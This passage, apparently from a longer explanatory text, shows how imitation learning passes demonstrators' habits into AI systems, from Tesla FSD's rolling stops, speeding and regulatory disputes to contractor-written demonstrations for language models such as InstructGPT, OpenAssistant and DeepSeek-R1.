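If 2% of clips of some situation show a driver braking dangerously late, and the graders keep 5% of those and 80% of the rest, late braking falls from 2% of the data to about 0.1%. If only 0.5% of clips at stop signs show a full stop, and the graders keep full stops twice as often as rolling stops, full stops rise only to about 1% of the data.

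Grading therefore works well against individual errors, but it works against a shared habit only if the graders reject that habit almost every time. Graders told to look for five-star driving may not do so, since a passenger is unlikely to deduct a star for creeping through an empty junction at walking pace.

### The habit at the stop sign

In August 2023, Musk livestreamed a drive through Palo Alto using the then-unreleased version 12 of Tesla's software. According to *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023), Musk said that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of code for controlling the car and that version 12 had almost none of it. Version 12 had no code for stopping at stop signs. At one junction, the car slowed down but crossed the painted stop line without stopping.

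Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's Autopilot software team, was also in the car and said that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* gives a slightly different account, in which Musk put the figure at 5% and his colleague corrected him, saying that 0.5% of drivers come to a complete stop at *all* stop signs.

The difference in wording matters because a cloned policy learns from the share of stops that are complete, not the share of drivers who always stop fully. If every driver stopped fully half the time, and Tesla observed each one at eight stop signs, only about 0.4% of drivers would stop fully at all eight, but half of the recorded stops would be complete. Full stops might therefore make up far more than 0.5% of the pool. The 0.5% figure was a spoken remark, and neither account explains how Tesla counted.

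Musk said that Tesla had "artificially" trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. Neither account describes the method. If full stops make up 0.5% of the clips at stop signs, then by the mixture formula Tesla would have to give each one about 1,800 times the weight of a rolling stop for full stops to make up 90% of the training data. It could instead discard the rolling stops, which would leave 5,000 clips out of every million, or pay drivers to record correct stops.

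People who normally roll through stop signs may stop completely because a pedestrian is crossing or another car has priority. A network trained mainly on selected clips of these rare full stops could learn to stop for the pedestrian or the other car instead of the sign. To learn to stop at an empty junction, it needs examples of full stops at empty junctions, which are probably the rarest kind, but paid drivers can supply them on request.

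### The rolling stop that Tesla programmed

An earlier Tesla rolling stop did not come from imitation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, publishes the reports that manufacturers file when they recall a vehicle. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla describes "rolling stop" as a function that it designed and introduced in October 2020. The car would pass through a junction at up to 5.6 mph without stopping only if all of these conditions held:

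- The driver had enabled the function in the settings.
- The junction was an all-way stop, where traffic from every direction has a stop sign.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- The system detected no relevant moving cars nearby.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then agreed to disable the function in the 53,822 cars that might have it. The company knew of no crashes or injuries that the function had caused.

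Engineers can easily describe and remove a programmed habit because they can read its conditions and switch the function off. A network that learned to roll through stop signs by imitation has no such list of conditions, and it rolls through them whenever the scene resembles those in which its demonstrators did. Changing this behavior requires different training data or an added rule.

NHTSA pressed Tesla into a larger recall, of 362,758 cars, in February 2023. Fortune (2023) reports that the regulator's complaints included incomplete stops and failures to follow speed limits. The recall came six months before Musk demonstrated version 12, so these faults are not good evidence of imitation either.

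Human habit may still have shaped the programmed function, since engineers presumably allowed rolling stops because people make them. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore 'No Turn On Red' Signs*, which summarises Business Insider's interviews with 17 current and former Tesla labelling workers, reports that the company told some of them to ignore signs banning U-turns or right turns on red. One former worker understood the aim as making the car drive like a human, not like a robot that follows rules. If a Tesla then made a banned turn, watching it would not show whether the cause was customers making such turns, the company's choice to leave out the signs, or both.

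#### Violations that few drivers would demonstrate

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by FSD, covering about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, and 23 injuries. The two most common types were running a red light and moving into an oncoming lane. Six of the red-light cases were crashes with other vehicles, and four of those caused injuries.

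A shared habit does not explain these violations well, because some of the cars appear to have stopped at the red light and then driven into the junction while it was still red, which few people do. The network might be responding as it would at a stop sign or a legal right turn on red, where drivers stop and then go. But several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that something about the layout caused the errors. NHTSA had not established a cause when it opened the case.

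Bloomberg's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025) relays an NBC News report that NHTSA had raised the problem with Tesla and that six drivers had experienced it. The cause may be too few recorded examples rather than drivers' bad habits, because crossings with an approaching train are rare in everyday driving and behavioural cloning gives rare situations little weight.

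### Exceeding the limit with the traffic

To sell FSD in Europe, Tesla asked for exemptions from a United Nations regulation on driver-assistance systems. *Article 39*, the evidence Tesla published for that application, describes a network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". Tesla argues that regulations written for deterministic, rule-based systems do not fit such a network, and lists obedience to traffic rules among the "natural emergent properties" of this learning.

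Imitation can teach a car to obey traffic rules only to the extent that its demonstrators obeyed them. One of the application's five requests is for FSD to drive at a speed that suits the surrounding traffic, even when that exceeds the speed limit the car has detected.

Tesla supports the request with 708 randomly selected samples of driving by its European test cars. In every sample, the car was over the speed limit it had detected, another vehicle was travelling the same way nearby, and a function called "vision max speed" had raised the car's maximum speed above that limit. Tesla removed low-speed cases and compared the car's speed with that of surrounding vehicles in the remaining 680 samples. The car exceeded the median speed of those vehicles in 12 samples (about 2%) and was never faster than the fastest vehicle.

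The samples show that FSD seldom outpaces the traffic when it exceeds the detected limit. Tesla included only cases in which FSD exceeded that limit, so the samples can't show how often it does so. They also can't show how it behaves on an empty road. Some cases may not involve speeding, because the car may have misread the limit. Tesla presents the function as a correction for such errors, but the comparison does not separate misread limits from correctly read ones.

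A system can also pick up a habit from the drivers around it by matching traffic. Suppose the limit is 50 km/h and most cars are doing 62. A system that follows them at 60 passes Tesla's test, even if everyone in its training data obeyed the limit. Because the traffic-matching function was active in every sample, the study can't show what the imitation-trained network would have done without it.

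Design choices also cause some speeding. Tesla's Speed Offset setting let European drivers choose a margin of up to 50% above the limit, allowing 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. The US version has a "Mad Max" mode that sometimes drives far above the limit, according to Nedelea in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*.

#### Objections and decisions

In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first regulator in the European Union to approve Tesla's FSD. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that an EU committee might soon extend hands-off driving to the whole bloc based on one country's decision. In September, ETSC called on the European Commission and member states to reject two of the system's speed functions. Its main legal objection, in *Tesla FSD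 speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), was that the speed offset function violates both sets of rules.

Germany's transport ministry was more permissive. In October, it backed EU-wide approval with the offset capped at 10%, in effect endorsing a small version of drivers' speeding habit. According to Nedelea, the ministry accepted that slightly exceeding the limit can sometimes help traffic flow.

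On 3 November, RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the maximum speed offset from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The offset will also return to zero each time the car starts, and other speed-related functions will be off by default, according to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In Europe, Tesla is renaming the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

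By then, ten EU countries had approved the system individually, including Croatia, which had earlier shared Sweden's and France's concerns about speeding. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 member states with a large enough combined population. Member states may vote on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

These decisions limit what the driver can request and which functions are on by default, but they do not require Tesla to change whose driving the network imitates.

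### Conflicting styles in one dataset

Drivers who obey the same rules can still accelerate, brake and leave gaps differently. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, looked for scenes in which a set of 16 "drivers" split into two distinct groups of responses. Among scenes with enough drivers to judge, the drivers split by sideways position in about 7% and by speed or distance along the road in 14%. Averaging the drivers' paths would do the most harm in those scenes.

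One remedy is to label each recording by driving style, just as games used to train chess models are labeled by rating. But driving has no equivalent of a chess rating, and labels based on movement can reflect the situation rather than the driver. An earlier dataset, StyleDrive, sorted driving scenes into aggressive, normal and conservative. Zheng and colleagues found that the car was almost stationary in 77.5% of the "conservative" scenes. Even an aggressive driver looks cautious while waiting in a queue. The labels accounted for only 0.6% of the variation in peak acceleration.

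The researchers therefore represented style as a direction inside the network. They first trained a base planner on human driving. A planner is a policy that outputs the path the car should follow, in this case for the next five seconds. They then chose six other trained planners as teachers and fitted a small set of extra weights for each one, so that the base planner imitated that teacher. For a scene x, let h₀(x) be the base planner's internal description of the scene and h_p(x) the description with the extra weights for teacher p. The style is the difference between them, and the user can scale it:

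c(x) = h₀(x) + α[h_p(x) − h₀(x)]

The description c(x) goes to the part of the network that generates the path. At α = 0 the planner drives in its base style, and at α = 1 it fully adopts the teacher's style. To blend several teachers, the researchers average the teachers' extra weights in chosen proportions before computing the difference. None of this requires further training.

The planner was tested on about 12,000 recorded scenes. The driving score combines safety, progress and comfort, and its maximum is 1. Harshness measures how much harder a planner accelerates, brakes and jerks than the human drivers did. Human driving is 0, and one unit is a standard deviation across the planners compared.

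| Planner | Harshness | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driving | 0.00 | 0.948 |
| Base planner | 0.47 | 0.912 |
| GTRS (smooth teacher) | −0.01 | 0.899 |
| Base planner with the GTRS style | 0.05 | 0.903 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 (harsh teacher) | 2.70 | 0.912 |
| Base planner with the DiffusionDriveV2 style | 3.24 | 0.941 |
| Blend, 60% DiffusionDriveV2 and 40% GTRS | 2.66 | 0.954 |

One network could therefore reproduce both a smooth and a harsh style, and increasing α moved it gradually from its base style towards either. Blending the two was less predictable, because the harsh style dominated. The blend had a harshness of 2.66, compared with 1.96 for a weighted average of the two copied styles.

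The method did not copy every aspect of the teachers' styles. All six teachers kept larger gaps to other road users than the human drivers did, but the planner kept smaller gaps than the humans whichever teacher's style it adopted. Zheng and colleagues consider their gap measure preliminary, partly because most test scenes involve little interaction. The high driving scores also depend partly on a separate program that picks the best of 16 candidate paths. With only four candidates, the base planner's score fell from 0.912 to 0.883.

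Because the teachers are programs, the experiment does not show that the method can separate the styles of the people in a dataset. The 16 "drivers" were also planners, except for one entry that combined all the human recordings. Differences between drivers accounted for 46% of the variation in sideways jerk but only 0.5% of the variation in average speed. Each path starts at the recorded speed and lasts five seconds, which leaves little time for a faster or slower driver to stand out, so the low figure for speed is only weak evidence that speed depends more on the road and traffic than on style.

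### Taking a policy to another country

*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that recordings of real traffic reflect the driving habits of the region where they were made. Some datasets combine regions, such as nuScenes, a widely used collection listed in the survey, which comes from the United States and Singapore, where people drive on opposite sides of the road. Camera images can show which side applies, but for a rule with few visible cues, such as whether drivers may turn right at a red light, the network needs another source of information about its location.

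Tesla collected new demonstrations for Europe through a programme called "Golden Manual", in which trained operators drove about 1.95 million miles by hand, according to its application. Germany had the most miles of any listed country, with about 202,000, followed by the United Kingdom with 183,000 and France with 160,000. This changed the type of demonstrator as well as the place, because Tesla can instruct trained operators in ways it cannot instruct customers.

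Between June and November 2025, Tesla tested FSD in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome, on set routes that the network had not trained on. Each encounter with a road feature counted as one test, and the car passed if the safety driver did not have to intervene.

| Road feature | Tests | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Bus lane to avoid | 1,329 | 92.9% |
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 92.9% |
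| Motorway exit | 861 | 94.1% |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 97.5% |
| Roundabout | 6,974 | 98.9% |
| Junction | 73,230 | 99.2% |
| Giving way to a tram | 1,181 | 100.0% |

Tesla reports no safety-critical events in more than 230,000 tests. Its figures average almost four failed tests per run, on routes that took one to one and a half hours. A single intervention may, however, have counted as a failure in more than one test.

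Stop signs were among the features the car handled worst, as we would expect if it had learned rolling stops from human drivers. But it may also have missed some signs, and the published totals do not separate the two causes. Local convention is more likely to explain the results for bus lanes, since their markings and permitted uses differ between cities. The car had a perfect record with trams, so a feature that most American drivers seldom meet is not necessarily difficult.

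Tesla's totals cover only the system as it stood during the tests, so they do not show what FSD had to relearn. Finding out would require testing the network on the same routes before and after it was trained on the European demonstrations. If failures fell sharply at bus lanes but barely changed at ordinary junctions, the new demonstrations would have taught mainly local rules.

How safely people drive also differs between driving cultures. People driving Teslas themselves with the safety features on had 32 to 45% fewer minor collisions per mile in Europe than in North America, depending on the type of road. FSD in North America had 48 to 59% fewer than North American drivers, but only 13 to 29% fewer than European drivers. Differences in roads and traffic could explain part of the gap between the two regions. Tesla also cautions that the comparisons are observational. Drivers choose when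 to switch FSD on, and the company could not adjust for weather, congestion or time of day.

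## Language models trained on answers written by hired contractors

Tesla mostly selected its demonstrations from driving its customers were doing anyway, whereas chatbot developers have often hired people to produce demonstrations. A contractor receives a prompt, such as a request to summarise an article, and writes the answer a good assistant should give.

By this point, the language model has learned to predict text by training on a very large collection of web pages and other writing. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it further on the contractors' answers. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in an answer, the situation s is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the action a is the next token the contractor wrote. Training raises the probability of that token, as behavioural cloning raises the probability of a recorded steering command.

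According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, a model can pick up the format and phrasing of its demonstrations from a few thousand examples. The guide also argues that imitation can teach only what someone can demonstrate, which seems right, since many people can recognise a good sonnet but could not write one. Its claim that a model can at best match its demonstrator is too strict for a pool of demonstrators, because ChessFormer 1000 outplayed everyone it had learned from.

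In preference rating, a person ranks two or more answers, usually written by the model. Lodoen and Orchard (2025) explain in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some developers instead ask for a yes-or-no verdict or a written comment. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings, and reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. The chatbot learns the taste of someone who only ranks answers, but not how that person writes.

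### InstructGPT's contractors

OpenAI used both demonstrations and ratings to turn its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the process. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They chose them on four criteria:

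- how often the candidate agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, for example toxic, sexual or political
- how often the candidate agreed with the researchers' rankings of answers
- how well the candidate answered sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7
- which topics and cultural groups the candidate felt able to identify sensitive speech about

The cutoffs were roughly 75% agreement with the researchers and a score of 6 for the written answers. Only one of the four criteria measured writing. Selecting for agreement removes careless candidates, but it also makes the pool more uniform. The researchers then wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. If they settled a difficult case there, all 40 contractors could adopt the same solution. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects their own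 preferences as well as the contractors'.

Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey about their backgrounds. About three-quarters were under 35, half were men, and 89% had a university degree. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. These percentages match a total of 18 answers, so 22% is four people.

Lodoen and Orchard write that Filipinos and Bangladeshis make up 50% of all OpenAI crowd workers. That figure probably comes from this survey, in which eight respondents to a questionnaire for one project were Filipino or Bangladeshi. The survey also does not show how much each person wrote, which matters for any claim that the contractors' dialect influenced chatbots' vocabulary.

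The contractors' answers made up 12,725 demonstrations for training and 1,653 for validation. The contractors also wrote the prompts for 89% of the training demonstrations, so they chose most of the situations the model learned from. There were fewer separate tasks than demonstrations, because the researchers made several demonstrations from some instructions by varying the examples included in the prompt.

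Answers averaged 38 tokens for prompts written by contractors and 88 for prompts from OpenAI's customers. Customers' prompts accounted for 11% of the demonstrations, but if training counts every token equally, the answers to them made up about 22% of the material the model learned to reproduce. Longer answers then get more weight, as do the longer recordings of robot operators who work slowly.

Ouyang and colleagues compared this small dataset with two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Contractors rated GPT-3 slightly higher after fine-tuning on the dataset's roughly 13,000 demonstrations than after fine-tuning on about a million examples from either collection. The public collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to grade, such as classification, whereas customers mostly wanted open-ended writing. The kind of demonstration therefore mattered more than the number.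 However, the comparison favoured the contractors' data because the test prompts were similar to the training prompts and the judges came from the same team as the demonstrators.

#### The test on new raters

To find out whether InstructGPT suited only the people who had trained it, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of contractors from the same companies. This group took no screening test and supplied no training data, but preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did.

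The researchers also split the original contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' ratings and tested them on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's preferences, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

Both tests concern ratings, so neither shows whether 40 other writers would have produced a different chatbot. GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, so even people with very different tastes could agree that InstructGPT was better. Testing the writers' influence would require fine-tuning separate copies of the same model on different writers' answers to the same prompts.

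### OpenAssistant's volunteers

OpenAssistant, an open-source project, collected its demonstrations from volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 161,443 messages, including 69,614 replies written in the role of the assistant. More than 13,500 people contributed messages and ratings in 35 languages. The project checked messages after they were written instead of giving contributors a hiring test. Volunteers rated one another's messages, moderators deleted bad ones, and a leaderboard rewarded people whose replies ranked highly.

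The much larger pool may not have been more varied. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. The organisers advertised the survey on the project's chat server, so it probably over-represents the most active members. Spanish was the second most common language, which Kilcher and colleagues attribute to publicity from well-known figures in the Spanish machine-learning community. A few "power users" wrote a significant share of the data.

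The organisers' guidelines gave these scattered volunteers some shared habits. When a user asked for an opinion, for example, they were supposed to present at least two common viewpoints without endorsing any. On questions about medicine, law or chemistry, they had to warn that the assistant could be wrong. Kilcher and colleagues found that models trained on the data followed the guidelines quite consistently, so written rules can shape a model's behaviour even when its thousands of demonstrators have never met.

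Some users found OpenAssistant's models less robotic than commercial chatbots. That might reflect the volunteers' more casual writing, but the evidence is anecdotal.

### How a few prolific writers can dominate a dataset

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets that recorded which worker had written each example. In MNLI, workers read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, they wrote multiple-choice questions. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model by current standards, to choose the correct answers. The workers wrote test questions rather than demonstrations of how to answer them, but a model can learn writers' habits from either.

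| Dataset | Writers | Examples | Share from the top five writers | Effective number of writers (at most) | Accuracy without writer's identity | Accuracy with writer's identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 11,096 | 70% | 10 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 5,457 | 53% | 12 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| MNLI | 380 | 402,517 | 22% | 67 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The effective number of writers is 1/Σᵢ wᵢ², where wᵢ is writer i's share of the examples. If writers' errors are independent and equally large, pooling the examples cancels those errors only as well as it would with this many writers contributing equally. The values in the table are upper limits, calculated as if everyone outside the top five had written the same number of examples. CommonsenseQA had 132 writers, but its effective number was at most about ten.

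This concentration is partly deliberate. Geva and colleagues describe a common practice of finding a few good workers and having them write a great deal. This can raise the average quality, but with fewer independent writers, their individual quirks cancel out less.

In the first experiment, the researchers added a code identifying the writer to each example. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Knowing the writer helps a model if the writer has a habit that gives away the answer. For example, if one writer tends to make the correct option the longest, a model that recognises the writer can choose the longest option without understanding the question.

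A model can often recognise who wrote an example from the text alone. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to identify the five most prolific writers in each dataset. They measured its success with the F1 score, which combines the share of a writer's examples that the model finds with the share of its attributions that are correct. A perfect score is 1. BERT scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA's top writers, 0.8 on the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, and below 0.5 on each of MNLI's top writers. Deleting writers' names from a dataset therefore does not stop a model from learning different habits for different writers.

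#### Questions by new writers

The researchers next trained on all the examples except those by five minor writers, and tested on the examples by those five. They repeated this with five such groups per dataset and compared the results with those from random splits of the same size, in which the same writer's examples could appear in both training and test data.

On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower for all five groups. The change in accuracy ranged from 9.5 points lower to 6.5 points higher on CommonsenseQA, and from 4.6 points lower to 2.5 points higher on MNLI. Each CommonsenseQA group supplied about 100 questions or fewer, so much of the variation on that dataset may be noise.

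Geva and colleagues tested whether new writers had simply written harder questions. They held out one prolific writer at a time, then moved 10, 20 or 30% of that person's examples into the training data without increasing its total size. Accuracy rose rapidly by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A few examples should have helped little if the questions were just difficult, so the gain suggests that BERT had been unfamiliar with the writer.

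Accuracy on MNLI hardly changed. That dataset has far more examples, and they are more evenly divided among writers, so either difference could explain the result. Modern models are trained on far more text than BERT was and may depend less on the habits of particular writers, but the choice of model does not change a dataset's effective number of writers.

### Style transfers more easily than knowledge

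A contractor's answer contains both a writing style and some knowledge of the subject. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much of each a model learns by imitation in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Their demonstrator was ChatGPT, which was then much stronger than the open models available to researchers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Meta's open model LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, collected from public websites.

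The fine-tuned models soon sounded like ChatGPT. The table compares their answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers with each other, which gives a rough upper limit on similarity because ChatGPT's answers vary.

| Similarity to ChatGPT's answer | LLaMA before fine-tuning | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
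| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Answers with an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |

Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But fine-tuning did not improve the models' scores on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, and sometimes lowered them. On Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, the larger LLaMA model scored 20 before fine-tuning and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. The raters were apparently impressed by confident, well-organised answers and missed the errors.

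Some of that drop may come from the style of the answers. The test accepts only answers that match the expected wording, so a model that has learned to answer in full paragraphs can lose marks even when its answers are correct. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect that the conversational training data conflicts with the tests.

Narrow imitation worked much better. After fine-tuning on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT generated, the larger model scored 27, which closed almost two-thirds of the gap. This training matched the test's subject and short format, so the improvement also reflects both knowledge and style.

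Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training, and that fine-tuning mainly changes how it presents that knowledge. If so, hiring doctors to write a few thousand answers could make a chatbot sound like a doctor without giving it much medical knowledge. Demonstrations that contain facts the model has never learned may even train it to guess. The models in the study were small and are now old, but the concern applies wherever the demonstrator has much more knowledge than the model.

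The models also produced less toxic text as the amount of imitation data grew, because they learned to decline the kinds of request that ChatGPT declines. A model can learn to refuse from examples without acquiring new knowledge.

Even correct demonstrations can do some damage by teaching a style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple model that chooses among outputs, more than one of which may be right. Fine-tuning teaches it to prefer the demonstrator's version of the right answer. Because the same parameters also determine which answers the model treats as right, learning that preference can disrupt correct predictions it had already learned. The proof covers single-token answers from a linear model. The same mechanism may operate in large language models, but the proof doesn't establish that it does.

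### What the writers' expertise changes

Comparing writers directly requires training the same model on different people's work. *Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels* (2024) did this for the narrow task of identifying which uses of a product a customer review mentions. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model separately on annotations from experts, two commercial vendors and two OpenAI models.

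The model trained on one vendor's data did significantly better than the model trained on the other's, but both did significantly worse than models trained on the remaining sources. Workers at both vendors tended to list few uses, and the models trained on their data learned to do the same.

*REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) studies annotators who choose from a fixed list of labels, such as whether a comment is a personal attack. In one dataset, individual annotators agreed with the reference answers between 9% and 100% of the time. The researchers' method estimates each annotator's reliability during fine-tuning and gives unreliable annotators less weight. On three datasets with annotators of very unequal quality, it beat the best of the alternatives, which included taking a majority vote first, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. The researchers built the training pools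 from the most and least reliable annotators, so the benefit would probably be smaller in an ordinary pool.

Written answers are harder to study this way than labels, because two experts can write good answers that share hardly a sentence, while two reliable annotators will usually pick the same label. REALM therefore supports the general point that models absorb unreliable people's errors, but it does not show how much better a chatbot becomes when specialists write its demonstrations.

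### Recordings of people using computers

Developers also pay skilled people to record their work. For *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025), annotators from a data-labelling company completed more than 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop applications. They chose everyday tasks themselves, such as drafting a document or editing a spreadsheet. *CUA-Suite* (2026) adds continuous video of expert users' work, so agents can learn whole workflows as well as where to click.

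Recording annotators as they use a computer is closer to teleoperating a robot than to writing answers. Each recording pairs what was on the screen with the annotator's next click or keystroke, which the agent learns to predict. The agent could therefore learn to do things in the same order as the annotators, even when that order is roundabout. If most annotators open a menu to do something that a keyboard shortcut does faster, the agent will probably open the menu too.

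*OpenCUA* (2025) introduces a program that runs in the background on annotators' own computers. It records the screen, mouse and keyboard, along with the accessibility tree, a structured description of the buttons and text on the screen. One task can produce thousands of small mouse movements and key presses, which the researchers condense into fewer, meaningful actions. Condensing them probably removes much of the annotator's hesitation but keeps the route they took through the task, much as retiming a robot demonstration does.

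Recording people on their own computers makes the settings more realistic, but it may reintroduce the hidden-knowledge problem seen in AgiBot's block experiment. People who remember where they saved a file can open the right folder without searching.

Earlier projects asked annotators for perfect demonstrations. *OpenCUA* argues that this limits an agent's ability to notice and correct its own errors, and its program lets annotators review and edit their recordings before submitting them.

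Some pools also include programs. *ScaleCUA* (2025) combines recordings from expert operators with recordings from simple programs that explore an application by trying its controls in turn. The programs cover many screens but have no goal, so only the human recordings show how to complete a task.

### What survives reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which most chatbots go through after supervised fine-tuning, could in principle erase the writers' habits. But it usually starts from the fine-tuned model and can reward only answers that the model already produces at least occasionally. The search agent in *What Broke & Why* needed fine-tuning on examples before reinforcement learning, because without it the agent produced nothing well-formed enough to grade.

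InstructGPT's training also included a direct penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. For a prompt x and an answer y, reinforcement learning maximised the average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the policy in training, π_SFT is the policy after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Leaving aside an additional term that protects the model's earlier abilities, the best possible policy satisfies

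π(y₁|x) / π(y₂|x) = [π_SFT(y₁|x) / π_SFT(y₂|x)] × exp[(r₁ − r₂)/β]

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of answers y₁ and y₂. If the two scores are equal, the answers keep the relative odds they had after fine-tuning. Suppose contractors began 70% of their answers with a polite greeting. If the reward model scores answers with and without the greeting equally, the final model will still greet users 70% of the time.

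Even a slight preference can change this. A score difference of 0.1 corresponds to raters choosing one answer over another 52.5% of the time. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, that difference would multiply the odds of the preferred answer by e⁵, or about 148, at the optimum, cutting the greeting from 70% of answers to less than 2%. Real training stops well short of the optimum, so the actual change would be smaller.

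Ratings can also introduce a habit. When someone asked InstructGPT what would happen if a cannonball hit a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that no one could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this kind of hedging arose partly because they had told raters to reward humility.

*Value Drifts* (2025) reports experiments in which supervised fine-tuning largely set the values that models expressed. Further training on widely used preference datasets changed those values little or not at all. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets tended to express similar values, so the ratings did little to favor one set of values over another. When the researchers created preference data in which the two answers differed sharply in values, training on it could override the values set by fine-tuning. The size and direction of the change also depended on the training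 algorithm.

Many developers now use reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to mathematics or programming problems, regardless of style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* shows that, in its simple model, such training creates no preference between two correct outputs that start out equally likely. However, fine-tuning on human answers rarely leaves two correct outputs equally likely.

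In the simplest version of this training, each output i has an adjustable score, and its expected update is proportional to pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where pᵢ is the output's probability, rᵢ its reward and r̄ the average reward. Suppose one correct wording has a probability of 60%, another correct wording 20% and a wrong answer 20%. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so r̄ is 0.8. The first wording's expected update is then proportional to 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the second's to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The wording the demonstrators favoured becomes more likely relative to the other, even though both earn the same reward.

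In DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, a stylistic choice persisted through a long training process. Its predecessor, R1-Zero, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without first training on human demonstrations. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model then used their versions as examples for rewriting more. DeepSeek preferred reasoning in the first person, and R1 uses "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to use "we" or avoid first-person pronouns.

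DeepSeek ran two rounds of reinforcement learning after the annotators' work. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a model trained on the edited data wrote about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek then returned to the original base model and fine-tuned it on these. The habit of saying "I" therefore reached R1 through text written by another model. Nothing suggests that the rewards discouraged this habit, so R1 is evidence only that a style can survive reinforcement learning that doesn't discourage it.

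Training on model-generated answers makes the demonstrator pool harder to define. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that many reasoning models start from examples that developers generated with existing models, then filtered and polished. A few annotators can therefore influence hundreds of thousands of demonstrations that no person wrote.

Differences in ability can outlast reinforcement learning too. *Vela* (2026) describes a language model fine-tuned on examples derived from users' behaviour. The researchers gave this model and Qwen3.6 the same reinforcement learning on 2,000 tasks. On the project's own benchmark, the model with the extra fine-tuning then scored 66.2 and Qwen3.6 scored 58.5. The researchers had picked the version of their model with the best overall results beforehand, and longer reinforcement learning might have narrowed the gap.

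## Whether Nigerian English explains chatbots' use of "delve"

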